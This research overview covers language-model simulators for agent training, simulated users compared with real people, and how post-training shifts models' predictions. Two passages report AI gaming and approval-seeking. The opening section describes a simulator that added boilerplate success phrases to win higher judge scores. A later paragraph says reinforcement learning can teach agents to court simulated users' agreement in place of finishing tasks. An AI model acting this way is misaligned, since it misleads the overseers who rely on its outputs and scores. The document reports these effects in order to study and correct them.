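### Errors that reach the agent

An agent that practises in a simulator might learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, just as a planner may choose an action because its model overestimates the action's value. There is little direct evidence of this with language models as simulators, but the Qwen team saw something similar while training their simulator. The simulator began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. The team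 responded with stricter grading and the programs that check facts, whose results such phrases cannot affect.

*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) judges a simulator's errors by how they change what the agent learns. Many reinforcement learning methods have an agent attempt the same task several times, then reinforce each attempt according to how far its reward is above or below the average. If all eight attempts at a task fail but the simulator counts them all as successes, every attempt is exactly average and the agent learns nothing from the task. If the simulator counts only one as a success, that attempt is 7/8 above the average and the others are 1/8 below it, so the agent learns to repeat a failure. The second case does more damage, even though the simulator is right about seven of the eight attempts. The paper therefore examines which groups of attempts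 to check in the real environment when only a few can be checked.

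## How well do language models predict people in conversation, and what does assistant training change?

In a conversation, the user takes the place of the game. The assistant's replies are the actions, the user's messages are the observations, and the hidden state includes what the user wants and already knows. In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues describe two things such a model can simulate, the human user and external systems such as websites.

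Suppose half of the customers who report a broken kettle want a refund and half want a new kettle. When the assistant offers a new kettle, 90% of those who want one accept, as do 20% of those who want a refund. A good model of customers gives acceptance a probability of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.55. If a customer accepts, the probability that they wanted a new kettle is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82.

Predictions about people are harder to test than predictions about games, because a researcher can restore a saved game and try another command but cannot send the same customer through the same conversation twice. Most studies therefore compare simulated users with groups of real ones.

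### Reversing the roles

Developers usually make a simulated user by telling an assistant to play one. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained models for the part instead. They started from base models and used 384,336 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, setting aside about a tenth for testing and tuning. Training worked as follows:

1. GPT-4o read each conversation and wrote a short summary of what the user wanted, without the details.
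2. The model received the summary and the conversation so far, and a log loss on the user's next message.
3. After the assistant's last reply, the correct prediction was a marker that ends the conversation.

The summary supplies part of the hidden state, so a developer can choose what the simulated user wants.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average log loss. On conversations from a different collection, the researchers' 8-billion-parameter user model, UserLM-8b, had a perplexity of 7.4, or a loss of 2.0 per token. The base model it started from had a perplexity of 40.9, and the assistant version of that base model had 36.3. The base model predicted users poorly without further training, but it was a better starting point than the assistant. Among user models that started from assistants, the larger one had the higher perplexity (27.3 compared with 18.5).

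The table compares UserLM-8b with GPT-4o playing a user.

| Measure | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the words of the summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1 score out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Rating by a detector of human writing | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
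| Sticking to the original request | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

In the test of staying in role, the model plays a user who has asked a multiple-choice question. The assistant says it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o gave an answer in most cases, although a person who asks such a question presumably doesn't know it.

Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o, as the assistant, attempt 65 mathematics and programming tasks with each simulated user. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower figure more realistic, but they did not run these tasks with people. UserLM-8b revealed only about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and it added many demands that were not in the task. Some of the drop may therefore come from UserLM-8b misstating the problem.

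### Simulated customers and real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. A language model normally plays the customer. The people played the customers in all 165 tasks, following the same instructions and talking to the same agent as the simulators.

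For each habit, such as writing short messages, they scored the match between a simulator's rate M and the human rate H as

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns and GPT-4o in 1.0%, for a similarity score of 6.7. People were polite in 15.3% of turns and GPT-4o in 49.0%, for a score of 47.6. An overall index combines such scores with how often the agent succeeded and how the customers rated it. On this index, the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

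Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might only ask for help with a return. They also complained less when something went wrong. This made the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, more often with most general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% of the time with the simulator it did best with. When the researchers described these differences to GPT-5-mini and asked it to behave more like a person, some of its habits improved, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

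UserLM-8b did worse than GPT-4o here, scoring 62.0 to GPT-4o's 71.2, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The reversal is probably due to differences between the two studies' tasks. A summary in *Flipping the Dialogue* leaves most of the details open, whereas a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions, such as which flight to book and what to refuse. Zhou and colleagues say agents had low success with specialised simulators because the simulators are weak at following such instructions. Predicting what users in general will write next is evidently different from playing one particular user. The people in this study were also playing a part, so they may have behaved differently from customers with their own money at stake.

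Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. They ran each task five times with a simulated customer and chose three at each level from no successes to five, so the simulated average was 50%. The average with American participants was 45.2%, but at some success levels the difference was larger, and it went in both directions. Tasks that always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and tasks that succeeded in three of five simulations succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Some of the gap for tasks that always failed in simulation would appear even with a perfect simulator, because a task with a true success rate of 30.8% fails five times in a row about 16% of the time.

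The simulator was also more accurate for some people than for others. The gap between simulated and real success rates averaged 11.7 points across the levels for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% of the time, compared with 50.6%), a difference that a benchmark with one kind of simulated customer would miss.

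Errors in a simulator matter more if an agent trains on it. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often agree with an assistant's mistakes, and that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to seek this approval instead of completing the task. One response is to build better simulators, such as the 9-billion-parameter model described in *MIMESIS* (2026), which combines training on human conversations with reinforcement learning on 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. In eight environments, agents that practised with it did better than agents that practised with GPT-5.5. The advantage held when nine other language models played the user, so the agents had not merely adapted to one simulator. But these models may share habits that people do not have.

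### Prediction after assistant training

Assistants play users poorly, which suggests that post-training makes a model's predictions worse. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly by comparing two families of base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. On nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, recent news and conversations with assistants, the RLHF models consistently had higher perplexity than their base models. Their perplexity was still higher after further training on text of the same kind.

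After assistant training, the Llama 2 models ranked possible words less accurately. The researchers measured this with a version of Shannon's guessing game, counting how many wrong words each model ranked above the true last word of a passage. The average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the smaller model and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the larger one. Changing the temperature could repair much of the increase in perplexity if the models' probabilities had only become too extreme, but it cannot correct ranking errors because it never changes the order of the words.

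Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models to predict 10,050 choices that people had made in games with several rounds, such as haggling over a price. The base model's probabilities correlated better with the choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. The base model still did better about five times as often as it did worse when both models received the prompt in the chat format, which only the post-trained model had been trained on. Telling the models to predict what a human would do did not close the gap.

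The result reversed for simpler decisions. In comparisons on single-round games, post-trained models won about four times as often as they lost, and on choices between lotteries they won about twice as often. They also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves predictions towards what people ought to do. This helps when people follow the standard advice, but not when they bluff or retaliate in response to what happened earlier.

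Preference training could produce this shift even with perfect data. A standard form of it multiplies the base model's probability for each reply by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that 70% of customers write curt messages and 30% write polite ones, that raters give politeness one extra point of reward, and that β is 0.5. The probability of a polite message becomes

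0.3 × e² / (0.3 × e² + 0.7) ≈ 0.76

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) shows that if a model matches human behaviour, training it on any reward that scores some replies higher than others makes it match less well. If the model does not match, the reward can correct it only by encoding exactly the difference between the model's behaviour and people's. People's judgments of what is good to write are a different kind of data from what they write.

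### Why the range of continuations narrows

Li and colleagues also found that RLHF models write much more uniform text than base models. In 100 continuations of each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-token phrase for a prompt appeared, on average, in 60% of an RLHF model's continuations. Nearly all the RLHF models' answers to a question comparing two programming languages contained the same long phrases in the same order, with varied wording in between. The base models' answers shared no such sequence of phrases, even though the researchers had adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of short phrases.

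The researchers propose that this uniformity helps a model to act. A long answer is easier to plan if the model can rely on what will come later in it. As in other long rollouts, even a small chance of going off course at each step adds up. A model that imitates many writers has to keep unlikely turns possible, because some writers take them, but a model that acts can rule them out. As evidence, the researchers predicted upcoming tokens more accurately from an RLHF model's activations than from a base model's when each was writing its own text.

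They argue that limited capacity makes some trade-off between predicting and acting unavoidable. The argument explains why a model would narrow its own replies, but it doesn't show that the model must get worse at predicting other people's text, because one network can use different probabilities for different speakers. Those predictions could instead get worse through forgetting, since post-training usually puts no loss on them. Training to predict environments also made the agents in *Qwen-AgentWorld* better at acting, which would be surprising if the two abilities always competed.

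The narrowing has other possible explanations. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites evidence that raters systematically prefer familiar text, and that the names and professions that recur in models' stories come from preference data. If so, part of the uniformity reflects raters' taste and does not help the model plan. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists the chat format among the causes, and cites a finding that raising the sampling temperature does not restore the lost variety.

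### What the probabilities mean on the model's own turns

In the key game, a base model gives "under" a probability of 0.7 at the first command because 70% of players look under the mat. Suppose developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for opening the door, and it learns to look in the vase first. Its probabilities are now a policy for its own actions instead of an estimate of other people's behaviour. It gives "in" a probability close to 1, which is badly wrong as an estimate of what the recorded players would do but correct for what the model will do, because the program draws the next token from these same probabilities.

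The change appears in the model's entropy, which is its expected log loss if the next token follows its own probabilities. Entropy is 0.69 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of five post-trained models as they read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 questions. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 had about the same entropy on its post-trained version's answers as on other models' answers. The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

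This agrees with *Predicting vs. Acting*, where RLHF models gave their most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9 when continuing their own text, but were slightly less certain than base models on human text. Both studies suggest that the narrowing depends heavily on whose text the model is continuing.

G. and Lindsey also found that, for open-ended questions, post-trained models had largely settled on a topic before writing the first token. Entropy rose when the researchers began the reply on a different topic. They describe the overall change as a move from simulating a character to enacting it. A simpler mechanism may explain part of this change. Even a base model's predictions become more certain after a run of tokens to which it assigned high probability, and text a model has written itself usually consists of such tokens.

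OLMo 3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of its training, so researchers could check when the effect appears. After training on example replies, the effect appeared only in the assistant's turns. After preference training, it also appeared when the researchers presented the model's text as a user's message or without any chat format.

### Do predictions of the other person survive?

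A coin toss is a good test because the correct probability is known. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to request. Heads meant a harmless question about dice, and tails meant a request for help poisoning a city's water. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, it favoured the tasks it prefers as an assistant, while its base model did not.

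Anthropic also gives a contrasting example in which, without the chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats as though it were part of a data file, much as a base model might. The company reports that continuations without the chat format usually resemble those of pretrained models. This is an informal observation, and a model can produce text that looks like a base model's without assigning the right probabilities.

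*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the coin test on open models with 100 pairs of tasks. Each pair appeared in four versions to cancel out any bias toward the word "heads" or the first task. Base models gave the harmless outcome a probability near ½. The post-trained Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters gave it an average probability of 0.83, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion gave it 0.54. A model that always gave 0.83 would have an average loss of 0.98 on a fair coin, compared with 0.69 for the correct prediction of ½.

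The bias probably doesn't come from what the model learned about users, because safety training contains many harmful requests and should teach a model to expect more harm from users, not less. Nguyen also tested versions of Llama that other researchers had trained to give bad advice in response to ordinary user questions. Their predictions of the user changed along with the assistant's character. Training on reckless sports or financial advice reversed the bias, and training on bad medical advice erased it.

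In OLMo 3.1, the bias appeared during preference training on chat replies. It did not appear in a related OLMo model whose preference training compared stronger and weaker reasoning, so the bias seems to depend on what developers reward. An assistant with this bias would be an unreliable simulator for planning because it would too often predict the outcomes it favours.

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 post-trained models answer a question and then write the user's next message, with no instructions about how to play a user. They counted how many of these messages responded to the answer. When it always chose the most likely token, the largest Qwen3.5 model solved 96.8% of a set of school mathematics problems but wrote such a message after only 0.8% of them. Qwen models mostly repeated the original question, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly repeated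 the assistant's answer. The test counts an empty message as a failure, even though satisfied users often write nothing more, but empty messages were a minority of the failures.

The models still had some of this ability. Sampling at a temperature of 1 raised the share of fitting user messages from 0% to 22% for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Cutting off the end of the assistant's answer raised the share from 1% to 55% for another model, GLM-4.7, whose messages included requests to finish the answer.

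Shekkizhar and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to collaborate better over several turns, without training it on the user's messages. One version learned from example conversations. On an instruction-following test, the share of its predicted user messages that were fitting rose from 1% to 48%, but its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. Another version was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for how the whole conversation went. Its share of fitting user messages rose only to 10%, while its mathematics accuracy rose to 67.4%. At least in this small model, training to act improved the prediction of users when the reward depended on what the user did next.
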